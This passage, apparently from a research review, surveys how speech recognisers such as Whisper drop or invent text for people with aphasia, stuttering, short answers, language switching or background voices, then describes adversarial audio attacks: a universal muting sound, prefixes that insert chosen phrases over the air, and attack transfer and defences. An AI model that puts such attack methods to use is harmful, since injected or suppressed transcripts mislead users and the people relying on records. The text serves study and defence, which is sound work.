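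Five annotators made the reference transcripts by correcting the output of an earlier CrisperWhisper model. Only one person worked on each recording, and two of the five made noticeably fewer corrections than the others. These weaknesses could shift a score by a point or so, but they can't explain a 36-point gap.

### When the decoder is a large language model

The interviews give no sign that LLM decoders invent more when silence has been removed, even though they have more learned text to draw on than Whisper's decoder. On VAD segments, the LLM-based recognisers Qwen3-ASR, Voxtral Mini and Phi-4-multimodal inserted between 1.1 and 1.4 passages an hour. Parakeet, a transducer, inserted 1.4, and Canary, a conventional encoder-decoder model, inserted 1.6. Schrottenbacher and colleagues did not run these five on the whole recordings, so the results do not show what an LLM decoder writes during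 a long silence.

LLM-based systems can also add text around an otherwise correct transcript. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024) describes outputs that begin with phrases such as "The transcription is". It treats more than two inserted words as a sign that the model may not have followed the instruction to transcribe. Nobody spoke these words, but a reader can easily recognise and remove them.

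A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4o-transcribe returns transcription text that appears to be completely different*, describes a more serious case. A user uploaded a recording of more than 14 minutes and received a guide to installing a version of the video game Doom, beginning with "Certainly!" The output changed with each attempt but was always unrelated to the recording, while a two-minute file caused no problems. The text resembles a chatbot's reply, as one might expect if an LLM decoder had received little usable information from the audio. But this is one person's unverified account, and a fault in how the service read the long file could have produced the same result.

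## Speakers whose ordinary speech exposes these failures

Many people repeat sounds, answer in a single word, switch languages within a conversation or pause for several seconds to find a word, and any of these can make a recogniser lose or invent text. Some of the evidence comes from natural speech, and the rest from recordings that researchers assembled from clips. The assembled recordings can isolate a cause but don't show how often the failure happens in everyday use.

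### Long pauses and aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder that makes it harder for people to express themselves in speech. It results from a brain injury, often a stroke, and long pauses are a common symptom. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's hosted Whisper on English interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with aphasia and a control group without it. The 437 participants talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures in their own words.

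The team divided nearly 40 hours of speech into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. The 5,335 segments from people with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, or about 46 words a minute. The 7,805 from the control group averaged 7.8 seconds and 16 words, or about 123 words a minute.

To find invented text, the researchers ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, because the text it invented often changed between runs. One participant said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. A program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the person had said. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of all segments.

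That is almost five segments per hour of audio. The true number was probably higher, because this method misses invented text that comes out the same both times, which could easily happen with a stock phrase.

The rest of the transcript was often highly accurate, and the invented passage usually followed the real words, so readers had no sign in the text that anything was wrong. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, which is about 71 segments, or one in every 185 tested. They sorted the harms into three broad kinds.

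| Harm | What the person was describing | What Whisper added |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual content or stereotypes | A boy about to take an umbrella | A claim that "he killed a number of people" |
| Invented names, relationships or health problems | A firefighter or other rescuer on the way | A worker who "sustained critical shock" |
| False authority, such as the voice of a video presenter or a link to a website | Cinderella dancing with the prince | "Thank you for watching!" |

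Many of the other inventions were repetition loops, which can leave the original meaning intact.

Invented text was disproportionately common for people who spent a larger share of the recording not speaking. This association alone doesn't prove that pauses caused the inventions, since the segments from people with aphasia were also twice as long. But a causal link is more likely given the experiment by Barański and colleagues, in which adding stretches of non-speech sound caused loops and stock phrases around correctly transcribed speech. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*, a linguist's commentary on the study, discusses the study's suggestion that noise rather than speech triggers the inventions. If so, anyone with a poor recording is at greater risk. The 187 segments with invented text came from both the aphasia group and the control group.

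The team also ran Google's older Speech-to-Text service on every segment, Google's Chirp only on those where Whisper had invented text, and services from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI on a subset. Comparing systems on segments chosen because Whisper failed on them is bound to favour its competitors. The team reran Whisper on such segments in December 2023, so it could check whether old inventions persisted but not whether new ones had appeared elsewhere.

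*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a similar test of a verbatim version of Whisper on the same AphasiaBank recordings. The model produced no harmful inventions but looped on ten of the recordings. Its developers removed the loops by deleting every token shorter than 50 milliseconds, since nobody can say a word that fast. They were testing their own model, again on recordings selected because another model had failed on them.

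The model that Koenecke and colleagues tested is now old. Mansoor and colleagues report that OpenAI described its hosted Whisper as large-v2 when it launched the service in 2023. The 1.4% figure comes from one service in one spring, so newer models need to be tested separately on this kind of speech.

### Invented sentences in medical records

The findings reached a wider public in October 2024, when the Associated Press reported that hospitals were using Whisper. For that report, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers who had seen Whisper invent text. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the report and the study are not fully independent.

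Some of the people interviewed gave rates far above 1.4%. A researcher who studies public meetings found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000. These figures count whole transcripts, though, while the aphasia study counted segments of about 11 seconds. If every segment had an independent 1.4% chance of an invention, a 20-minute conversation of about 110 segments would contain at least one with a probability of

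1 − (1 − 0.0142)^110 = 0.79

So even a rate that looks small can put invented text in about four in five conversations of that length. This estimate is rough because inventions cluster in some recordings and a service may process a long file differently from a short clip.

The report's medical example was a tool from Nabla, which had further trained Whisper on medical language. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The company knew that Whisper could invent text and said it was working on the problem. Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but Nabla deleted the original audio for what it called data safety reasons, so a clinician who doubted a sentence could check it only against memory.

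OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk domains. In their Associated Press report, Burke and Schellmann give no error rate for Nabla's tool and describe no patient harmed by an invented sentence. They point out that the confidentiality of medical visits makes such harm hard to trace. One of their examples, an invented medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics", came from the research recordings.

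Later studies confirm that Whisper large-v3 still writes text when nobody is speaking, and they show that how the audio is handled can make invented text far more or less frequent. Less is known about Whisper's use in hospitals, because these studies don't test Nabla's tool or measure how many invented sentences remain after a clinician's review. Use of the open model has not declined. The Associated Press reported 4.2 million downloads in a month for one recent version of Whisper, and Zolkepli put large-v3 at about 4.6 million a month in 2026, even though more accurate models exist for some languages.

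### Stuttering

Stuttering takes several forms, and they don't all affect a recogniser equally. Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, compared five of them:

- a block, in which the voice strains and the sound stops
- a prolongation, in which one sound lasts too long
- a sound repetition, such as "j-j-j-just"
- a word repetition, such as "when when are you"
- an interjection, such as "um" in the middle of a phrase

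The two researchers, who both stutter, took 2,621 three-second clips, 542 of them fluent, from podcasts with people who stutter. The first author transcribed every clip twice, once word for word and once without the disfluencies, and corrected more than a quarter of the existing labels. Many of the labeling errors came from confusing a stutter with an ordinary hesitation. A drawn-out "um", for instance, may be a prolongation or a sign that the speaker is thinking.

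The researchers ran Whisper large-v2 through OpenAI's service in 2024 and the open large-v3 model in 2025. They used a program to flag clips whose transcripts differed strongly between two runs or contained more than four added words, then checked the flagged clips by hand for invented text. The table gives the percentage of clips with invented text.

| Speech | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
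|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Stuttered, all forms | 14 | 2.9 |
| Prolongations | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Sound repetitions | 22.6 | 6.9 |

Sound repetitions cause the most trouble for both models. They account for more than half of the 61 stuttered clips on which large-v3 invented text. A decoder that receives the same sound several times in a row may start repeating its own output, and some transcripts fit that explanation. When one speaker repeated a sound in "all to", the transcript contained "oh" well over a hundred times.

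Whisper also transcribed repeated sounds as "oink oink oink", "woof" or "blah blah blah". Sridhar and Wu classify these insulting inventions as a separate kind of harm because they mock the way a person speaks. The newer model still produced them, although it had largely stopped inserting thanks to viewers or advertisements for websites.

The improvement from 14% to 2.9% is real but may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Large-v2 often added a stock phrase, a foreign sentence or a long unrelated passage. Large-v3 more often adds one or two words to complete a sentence, and the program would miss these if both runs added the same ones.

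Word error rate (WER), measured against the word-for-word transcripts, fell only from 43.5% to 41.4% on stuttered speech, while the rate of invented text fell by four fifths. On fluent clips, WER stayed at about 23%.

Large-v3 was also worse than large-v2 at transcribing repetitions. When a speaker said "which is which is terrible which is", it wrote "which is terrible which is terrible". It wrote "so just" where large-v2 had kept the repeated "j". Many people who dictate would welcome the cleaner text, but a speech therapist may need the repetitions, and some people who stutter want a transcript that shows how they talk.

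The speech in these clips is natural, but each clip was cut to three seconds, so Whisper has little context and the rest of its 30-second window is silence. The clips often end mid-sentence, which may cause Whisper to add an ending. The rates may therefore differ for whole podcasts. Such short clips also can't show lost sentences, or the early cut-offs that people who stutter experienced in Apple's test of its own recogniser.

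### Answers of one word

A short answer gives a recogniser less than half a second of sound and almost no context. In the 27 German survey interviews that Schrottenbacher and colleagues recorded, interviewers read out standard questions and people often replied with "ja" (yes), "nein" (no) or a number on a scale. Every recogniser missed between 13% and 23% of the single-word reference lines, except CrisperWhisper 2 on VAD segments, which missed up to 30%. The systems that received VAD segments missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words.

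These answers were spontaneous, and the recognisers included current models such as Qwen3-ASR and Parakeet, so the problem persists in models newer than Whisper. A VAD may reject a very short sound, but that can't explain all the missing answers, because the systems that received the whole recordings lost short answers too.

The losses barely affect WER. The questionnaire had 37 questions that every interviewer asked. If each had a one-word answer, a loss of 13% to 23% would remove about five to nine answers. A typical interview contains about 1,735 words across both speakers, so losing nine answers would add only half a percentage point to its WER, even though a survey researcher would lose almost a quarter of the data.

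Whisper large-v3 also mistranscribed numbers and negations. The table shows the percentage of each that two setups of the model transcribed correctly.

| Arrangement | Negations, such as "nicht" (not) | Number words |
|---|---|---|
| WhisperX, on speech segments | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Whole recording, with earlier text as context | 76.1 | 61.9 |

WhisperX scored best of the ranked systems on both measures, but it still got wrong or left out about one number in eight. The VAD-based systems had about twice the WER on interviewees' answers as on interviewers' speech. Interviewers spoke most of the words, so the average mostly reflects their clear reading.

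The true share of lost answers may be higher than 13% to 23%. The annotators made the reference transcript by correcting an automatic one, and a later check found that it was missing 55 stretches of speech. Most contained short answers, such as "ja vier" (yes, four), or remarks about the equipment. If an answer is missing from both the reference and a recogniser's output, comparing the two cannot reveal the loss.

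### When one of two languages disappears

People who speak more than one language often switch languages within a conversation. With many recognisers, the user must choose a language first, and that choice can determine whether speech in another language appears in the transcript.

Mansoor and colleagues built 400 recordings, each joining two clips in different languages with a 300-millisecond pause between them. English was one of the two languages in 100 of the recordings. The researchers considered a language lost if the transcript contained fewer than 20% of the words spoken in it. They tested every recording with both languages selected and again with automatic detection. They also tested the 100 recordings containing English with only English selected.

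The table gives the percentage of recordings with a lost language.

| System | Other language lost, only English selected | Other language lost, both selected | Either language lost, no English in the recording, both selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 99 | 40 | 58 |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 90 | 38 | 36 |
| Whisper Large V3, self-hosted | 86 | 33 | 87 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 85 | 60 | 93 |
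| Zoom Scribe | 62 | 62 | 85 |
| Qwen3-ASR, self-hosted | 38 | 20 | 46 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 35 | 12 | 23 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 25 | 9 | 28 |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 20 | 15 | 32 |
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 7 | 6 | 4 |

When a user selects English, Deepgram, Gemini and self-hosted Whisper leave out most speech in other languages. For the OpenAI services, Meta, AssemblyAI and Qwen, the setting works more like a hint. Some users may want other languages left out, for instance to keep a conversation in another language out of their notes. Others won't know that the setting does this, and may lose half a message.

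Zoom accepted only one language per session, so its first two figures are the same. In recordings that mixed English with another language, it dropped all the Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin but kept most of the Spanish, French and German.

ElevenLabs lost languages mainly because, by default, it waited until the end of the recording to finalise the text and treated everything as one block. The researchers made it finalise at every 300-millisecond pause and repeated the test on the 85 English recordings whose parts every system could transcribe reasonably well separately. The share with a lost language fell from 61% to 1%. The test favoured this setting because the gap between the two clips was exactly 300 milliseconds. A speaker who changes language without pausing would probably benefit less.

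How a service runs Whisper also affects how often speech is dropped. With both languages selected, GPT-Realtime-Whisper dropped one part of the English recordings in 11% of cases, the self-hosted version in 45% and the older Whisper-1 in 89%. Zolkepli writes that people choose Whisper for mixed Malaysian speech because it handles language changes gracefully. These results are a reason to test that assumption for each installation, at least for changes between sentences.

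**When a model drops one language, it sometimes writes other text in its place.** With only English selected, Gemini wrote nothing in place of the missing part in 92 of the 100 recordings. Self-hosted Whisper left a gap in 64 but wrote other text in 23. The researchers examined this text in the 50 recordings whose other language was Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin, and found that Whisper had translated the missing part into English in 18% of them. A translation may preserve the meaning, but the transcript then attributes English words to someone who never spoke them.

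With both languages selected, Deepgram wrote the other language in Latin letters in 34% of those 50 recordings. The Arabic and Mandarin parts mostly came out as strings of similar-sounding syllables, which preserve neither the original wording nor its meaning. Checking only for missing words would not reveal these syllables or the translations.

**Text in the wrong script can look like lost speech even when the model has recognised the words.** Urdu and Hindi sound alike but use different writing systems. Of 20 Urdu-only clips, AssemblyAI's Universal-3.5 Pro transcribed 18 mostly in Devanagari, the Hindi script, and Qwen and Meta each did the same for 17. Qwen did this even with Urdu selected, while AssemblyAI and Meta had no Urdu option. Zoom, which also had no Urdu option, transcribed 19 clips in Latin letters and had a WER of 102.5%. GPT-Realtime-Whisper used the Urdu script and had a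 WER of 12.3%. A reader who knows only the Urdu script can't read a transcript in Devanagari, but a high WER here is no evidence that sentences went missing.

The joined recordings imitate bilingual conversation poorly, because the speaker and the sound of the recording change whenever the language does, and nobody switches languages mid-sentence. A service that treats a new voice as background could therefore appear to lose a language. That doesn't undermine the comparison between language settings, because the recordings stayed the same and only the setting changed.

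### Several people talking at once

When a person dictates in a busy office, other people are often talking in the background. Mansoor and colleagues tested this with VOiCES, a public collection of audiobook sentences that its makers played through a loudspeaker in a room and recorded from a distance. The test used 100 sentences from 100 speakers, each in four versions: the clean original, the distant recording in a quiet room, and distant recordings with a television on or with babble (several people talking).

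The table gives WER in per cent, and for babble also the share of words missing from the transcript.

| System | Clean | Distant, quiet | Distant, television | Distant, babble | Words missing in babble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 38.7 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR, self-hosted | 2.3 | 10.5 | 16.3 | 50.9 | 21.9 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 2.2 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 52.5 | 27.2 |
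| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 2.3 | 4.8 | 13.2 | 59.6 | 45.5 |
| Whisper Large V3, self-hosted | 2.1 | 4.2 | 17.7 | 62.5 | 41.6 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 2.8 | 4.6 | 19.4 | 66.6 | 25.7 |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 2.4 | 6.5 | 25.6 | 77.5 | 70.4 |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.5 | 5.1 | 24.8 | 81.7 | 76.3 |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2 | 8.0 | 29.0 | 85.1 | 78.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 3.0 | 8.8 | 41.2 | 93.6 | 91.6 |
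| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 50.4 | 94.9 | 93.5 |

The systems are within about two points of each other on the clean sentences, but with babble the gap between Zoom and Deepgram is 56 points. When there are competing voices, most systems mainly leave words out, and some return almost nothing. ElevenLabs and Qwen instead get more words wrong than they leave out. Extra words, which would appear if a system transcribed the other people's speech, amounted to no more than 7% for any of these systems.

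Gemini's result has a separate cause. It returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 babble recordings, and the researchers counted these as empty transcripts. On the other 33, its WER was 40.3%, close to Zoom's average, though those recordings may have been easier. A person waiting to send a message has no text to send after either a timeout or a blank transcript, but a developer would need to fix a different part of the system for each.

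These recordings are partly artificial. The room and the distance were real, but the speech was played through a loudspeaker, so it doesn't reflect how people usually speak up when others are talking. All the recordings come from one room, and the sentences come from LibriSpeech, which some models may have seen in training.

The ranking of the systems in babble is almost the reverse of their ranking on whispered speech. The five with the lowest WER in babble (Zoom, Qwen, the two AssemblyAI models and self-hosted Whisper) lost the most whispered words in EARS. GPT-Live-Transcribe kept almost every whispered word in EARS but missed 78% of the words in babble. The study doesn't explain this pattern, and with only eleven systems, several of them related, it may be partly coincidence. Still, a developer who chose a service for people who whisper could end up with one that fails in a crowded room.

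## Audio designed to silence or mislead a recogniser

Adversarial audio is designed to make a recogniser lose or invent text, as pauses, whispers and competing voices do by accident. An attacker may want an empty transcript, one with part of the speech missing, a particular sentence that nobody said, or as many errors as possible.

Most of these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has a copy of the model and can calculate how each small change to the sound would change the model's output. This is easy with Whisper, which anyone can download. The developers of a closed service don't release their model, so an attacker has to compute the sound on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one.

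*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by how much of the speech the attacker knows. An attacker who has the complete recording can compute a disturbance specific to it, but only after the speaker has finished. A universal sound works on any speech, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. During a live conversation, an attacker can also use the words spoken so far.

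How the audio reaches the recogniser also matters. In a digital test, researchers alter the audio file itself. In an over-the-air test, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone records it along with echoes and room noise, which can destroy the sound's fine detail.

### Resistance to noise and resistance to attack

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that Whisper copes well with background noise but not with noise computed to mislead it. With full access to each model, they computed a separate disturbance for each of 75 LibriSpeech recordings and added it digitally. For comparison, they also tested random white noise with as much energy as the speech. The computed noise in the last column of the table had about 3,000 times less energy than the speech. All figures are WER in per cent.

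| Model | Unaltered | Loud random noise | Faint computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain, trained only on LibriSpeech | 2.4 | 89.1 | 75.9 |
| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 75.4 |
| Whisper medium | 1.5 | 36.5 | 49.5 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 45.3 |

Whisper small is much better than the similarly sized SpeechBrain model in random noise, but no better under attack. Whisper's large and varied training collection therefore helped only with random noise.

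A simplified calculation shows how such faint noise can be so effective. One second of audio has 16,000 samples. Suppose a tiny change to any one sample raises or lowers a wrong word's score by d. Random changes mostly cancel out, and their typical total is √16,000 × d, or about 126d. If an attacker chooses each change so that it raises the score, the total is 16,000d. Real networks are not this simple, but the attack exploits the same difference between random and chosen changes.

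Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper write "OK Google, browse to evil.com", the sentence from the earlier DeepSpeech example. They succeeded with 9 to 17 of the 17 recordings, depending on the model. The larger multilingual models needed louder disturbances.

Another of their attacks changed only the language that Whisper detected. On Whisper medium, this pushed WER above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, and the output was mostly nonsense that mixed the true language with the false one. A universal version, which added the same disturbance to every recording, was weaker but still raised error rates in every language tested. These tests were digital too. All the attacks except the universal version needed minutes of computation for each recording, so they could be used on uploaded files but not on live speech.

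### A short sound that ends the transcript

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed a universal sound that makes Whisper write nothing. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds and comes before the speech, which remains unchanged. Its purpose is to make the end-of-text token the most likely first token, whatever the person says afterwards. The objective is

maximise over a: Π_j P(y₁ = end-of-text | a ⊕ x_j)

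Here, a is the added sound, x_j is one of the recordings used to compute it, ⊕ joins the two, and y₁ is the first token of the transcript. The product is large only if the model is likely to stop immediately on every recording, so the resulting sound doesn't depend on particular words or voices.

The team tested eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and computed a separate sound for each. In digital tests on LibriSpeech recordings not used to compute the sounds, they produced empty transcripts for 97.8% to 99.7% of clips. On three other collections, including talks and television broadcasts, at least 92% of transcripts were empty. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

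The transcripts were empty because Whisper's decoder output its end-of-text token at the start. The team ruled out the model's no-speech rule as the cause after finding that it never classified the altered clips as having no speech.

The attack exploits the weakness that also causes accidental early stopping, and Whisper's confidence check accepts an empty transcript if the model gives stopping a high probability. In a long recording, though, the sound would affect only the first 30-second window, and Whisper would presumably transcribe the rest normally.

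The few clips that the attack failed to mute completely look even more like ordinary cases of dropped sentences. Most were longer clips. With Whisper medium, their transcripts averaged 43 words normally but only 25 with the added sound. Nearly all the differences were missing words rather than wrong or extra ones.

The attack shows that a fraction of a second of audio can stop Whisper from transcribing several seconds of clear speech. It doesn't show that everyday sounds often make Whisper stop early, because the muting sound came from a long search and the random sounds never had this effect.

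**An attack that removes only part of the speech may be harder to notice, but this is less certain.** In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) computed sounds that make the end-of-text token likely at any of the first several positions instead of only the first. They tested Whisper tiny.en and small.en digitally on 250 clips from recorded talks. They found that even complete muting of these small models required only about a quarter of the amplitude that Raina and colleagues had used. For partial suppression, they report that the amplitude could be roughly halved again and the sound shortened from 0.4 to 0.3 seconds.

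The evidence for this further gain is mixed. At the lowest recommended amplitude, tiny.en's WER rose to 97%, but its transcripts were only about 10% shorter than without the attack. A few long repetition loops could explain the high average. In a direct comparison, the partial version muted more clips than the complete version on tiny.en (97.9% against 80.4%) but far fewer on small.en (22.5% against 94.8%). Wong and Shen point out that the computation for small.en had not fully converged and that most results come from a single run.

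### Attacks on live speech

An attack that overlays a disturbance on someone's speech usually has to line up exactly with that speech. That is possible in a file but not in a conversation, where the attacker doesn't know when the person will speak or what they will say. A universal sound played before the speech avoids this problem. Raina and colleagues' muting sound already had this advantage, but they tested it only digitally and only for muting.

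In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) extended the idea to chosen text and to sounds played through the air. They computed the sounds with full access to 13 open models, including Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and versions of Meta's OmniASR. Their attacks have three aims, and they first tested the attacks digitally.

- Adding a chosen phrase at the start worked on between 92% and 100% of clips, depending on the model. The rest of the transcript changed little on wav2vec 2.0 and OmniASR, with error rates of 1% to 4% relative to the model's normal output. On Whisper, these rates were 10% to 21%.
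- Replacing the whole transcript with a chosen sentence worked on 84% to almost 100% of clips. The team tried this only on models with a text-generating decoder. The model writes the chosen sentence and then the end-of-text token, so the transcript contains invented text and loses all the real speech.
- General damage produced WERs of about 100% on Whisper and 151% to 181% on two OmniASR models. These scores don't reveal whether Whisper wrote nothing or wrote the wrong words.

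For the over-the-air tests, the team computed sounds that could work despite echoes, noise and a varying gap before the speech. A loudspeaker played them near a laptop while a phone or the car's speakers played recorded speech. The table gives the percentage of recordings whose transcripts began with the chosen phrase.

| Place | Average noise | Whisper base | OmniASR with an LLM-style decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
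| Office | 42 dB | 92 | 95 |
| Flat with a loud air conditioner | 60 dB | 90 | 92 |
| Parked car, engine off | 46 dB | 97 | 100 |
| Moving car | 66 dB | 83 | 77 |

These are high success rates for physical tests, but the conditions favoured the attacker. In the office and the flat, the loudspeaker stood within 20 centimetres of the laptop. The indoor tests repeated two recorded speech samples many times, and the car tests repeated one. The team also tested Whisper base with five people speaking freely, and the attack still worked on most attempts.

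An attacker who doesn't need to synchronise the sound also has more opportunities to use it. If a live system cuts the audio at a pause and the next piece starts with the attacker's sound, that sound can affect the transcript even in the middle of a meeting. In one demonstration, a sound played shortly before the end of a recorded meeting caused the open note-taking tool Meetily to add that the following week's meeting was cancelled, which nobody in the recording had said. In another, an added instruction made a voice assistant name Albuquerque as the capital of the United States. These single examples show that such attacks can work, but they don't establish how often.

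People nearby could hear the sounds. The team shaped them to resemble phone notifications and car horns, then asked 20 listeners, who did not know that any of the sounds were attacks, to rate how natural they seemed from 1 to 5. The attack sounds averaged between 2.4 and 2.9, while real environmental sounds averaged 4.1. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) also describes attacks played through the air as typically audible, and explores ways to make them less so.

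Xie and colleagues tried to adapt the sound to the conversation. Their system transcribes the first few seconds of speech and uses a language model to predict the next words. A second network combines the audio and the text to generate a disturbance for the following three seconds. They used wav2vec 2.0 both to compute the attack and to test it, on LibriSpeech clips. With one second of input audio and no delay, WER rose from 2.1% to 35.6%.

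The experiment imposed real-time limits on the attacker, but the sound never passed through the air and the target was not a live service. The 35.6% figure also assumes that the attacker needs no time to compute the disturbance, but computing it took 0.6 seconds on average. The table shows the effect of a delay, in per cent, when the attacker listens for one second.

| Attack | WER, no delay | WER, 0.5-second delay | WER, 1-second delay |
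|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and predicted words | 35.6 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| Same network, audio only | 15.2 | 19.6 | 14.5 |
| Universal sound, prepared in advance | 17.4 | 14.9 | 17.2 |

With a realistic delay, predicting words gives the attack little or no advantage over the universal sound, which needs no computation during the conversation. For longer listening times, the predictive attack's WER with a delay ranged from 11% to 21%, so the headline figure overstates how well the system could work against a live speaker.

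It is also unclear why the attack works. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted words with a transcript of what the person actually said next, WER without a delay fell from 35.6% to 23.5%. It should have risen if the attack depended on correct predictions. The researchers conclude that the text channel helps even when the forecast is wrong. Their comparison attack, which had access to the whole recording, reached only 17.0%. It was probably weaker than it could have been, because an attacker can ignore extra information and so should do at least as well with the whole recording.

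### From one model to another

An attacker who cannot download the target model needs a sound made for one model to work on another. In results so far, how well this works depends heavily on the attacker's aim, and muting transfers especially badly. A sound computed for Whisper tiny muted no clips on base, small or medium, and one computed for medium did no better on the smaller models.

Raina and colleagues suggest that this is because the end-of-text token has no natural sound. Every model has to connect the word "boy" with roughly the same speech, but each can represent the end of a text differently. They therefore tried to compute one sound for several models at once. One sound muted both tiny.en and base.en on more than 98% of clips but had no effect on small.en. No sound worked on all the models in the larger combinations.

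Attacks that cause general damage can transfer better to other models because they don't need to produce a particular token. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a network to convert a recording into a sequence of vectors that describe its sounds. They change these vectors slightly, and a vocoder, a network that generates audio, turns them back into speech. Unlike in most attacks, the disturbance is part of the regenerated voice rather than a separate layer of noise. The researchers computed the changes on Whisper small and tested the same altered recordings on other models.

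All the results in the next table are digital.

| Study | Aim | Computed on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | Empty transcript | Whisper tiny | Whisper base, small and medium | No clips muted |
| Wong and Shen | Partial loss | Whisper small.en | Whisper tiny.en | Transcript length almost unchanged |
| Xie and colleagues | General damage | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | WER up to 19% |
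| Xie and colleagues | General damage | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper small | WER within about 1.5 points of the normal 4% |
| Liao and colleagues | General damage | Whisper small | Whisper large | WER 53% |
| Liao and colleagues | General damage | Whisper small | wav2vec 2.0 | WER 42% |

Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw sound wave as input and assign letters or word pieces to short frames of audio. Whisper takes a spectrogram and generates text with a decoder. These differences could explain why the attack by Xie and colleagues worked on HuBERT but not Whisper. They don't guarantee protection, though, since the altered speech made by Liao and colleagues transferred from Whisper to the other kind of model.

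GhostPrefix includes one small test on a commercial service, in which Zoom also transcribed the voice-assistant demonstration and recorded only the person's real question. This suggests that a sound made for Whisper did not affect Zoom. Liu and colleagues take it as evidence that people would not notice the sound, but a recogniser's transcript cannot show what a person would hear. They leave systematic tests on commercial services to future work.

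Because these attacks transfer poorly, one possible defence is to transcribe the audio with two very different models and compare the results. Raina and colleagues mention this option but note that each extra model adds to the cost. An empty transcript from one model would be easy to spot if the other returned a full page.

### Defences and attackers who expect them

A defence can change the audio before it reaches the model or change the model itself. Olivier and Raj tested a simple form of the first, adding random noise to drown out the computed noise. On Whisper base, this reduced WER under their digital attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised WER on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. Stronger random noise raised WER on unaltered speech to 18.9% and gave no better protection.

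A low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies, does less harm to clear speech. Wong and Shen tested one digitally against complete muting of Whisper tiny.en. The filter reduced the attack's effect most with a cutoff of about 6,500 to 7,000 hertz. Mu-law compression, a telephony method that stores loud sounds less precisely than quiet ones, did not weaken the attack. Wong and Shen did not test either method against partial suppression.

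Liao and colleagues compared several defences on Whisper small, including filters, other changes to the audio, and adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked recordings paired with correct transcripts. The table gives WER in per cent for their digital tests on English speech.

| Defence | No attack | Muting sound | Altered and regenerated speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 99.5 | 75.4 |
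| Low-pass filter | 6.5 | 7.5 | 68.4 |
| WaveGuard, which transforms the audio | 6.8 | 7.6 | 57.0 |
| AudioPure, which regenerates the audio | 6.2 | 6.8 | 70.9 |
| PVP Vote, another preprocessing method | 4.8 | 79.5 | 78.6 |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7–5.9 | 5.9–6.1 | 67.2–71.3 |

Four of the five kinds of defence almost completely stop the muting sound, but none brings the error rate for the regenerated speech below 57%. A low-pass filter can disable a short, precisely computed noise by removing part of it, but this does not work when the disturbance is spread through the voice itself.

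The good results against muting also depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence, because Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended model. An attacker who expected a low-pass filter could look for a sound that still works after filtering. The GhostPrefix sounds already have to survive the limited frequency range of ordinary loudspeakers and microphones, so a similar filter would probably do less against them. Liu and colleagues did find that short clicks or claps over the sound noticeably reduced its success, but they give no figures.

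The Mandarin results from Liao and colleagues need more caution than the English ones. With the AudioPure defence, the character error rate was 27.7% for unaltered speech and 6.0% for speech with the muting sound. A defence should not make transcripts of attacked recordings more accurate than those of clean ones, so at least one of these figures may be wrong.

**Neural audio codecs show how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the test.** A codec compresses audio and then reconstructs it. A neural codec does this with trained networks and stores each moment of sound as a few entries from learned lists, called codebooks. It picks the nearest entry, much like rounding a number, so a small disturbance may disappear.

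Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three neural codecs and two conventional ones on 1,000 LibriSpeech clips. They fed the audio to the recogniser digitally and designed the attacks to cause transcription errors of any kind. In the first test, the attacker had full access to the recogniser but did not account for the codec. The table gives WER in per cent.

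| Treatment of the attacked audio | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 base |
|---|---|---|
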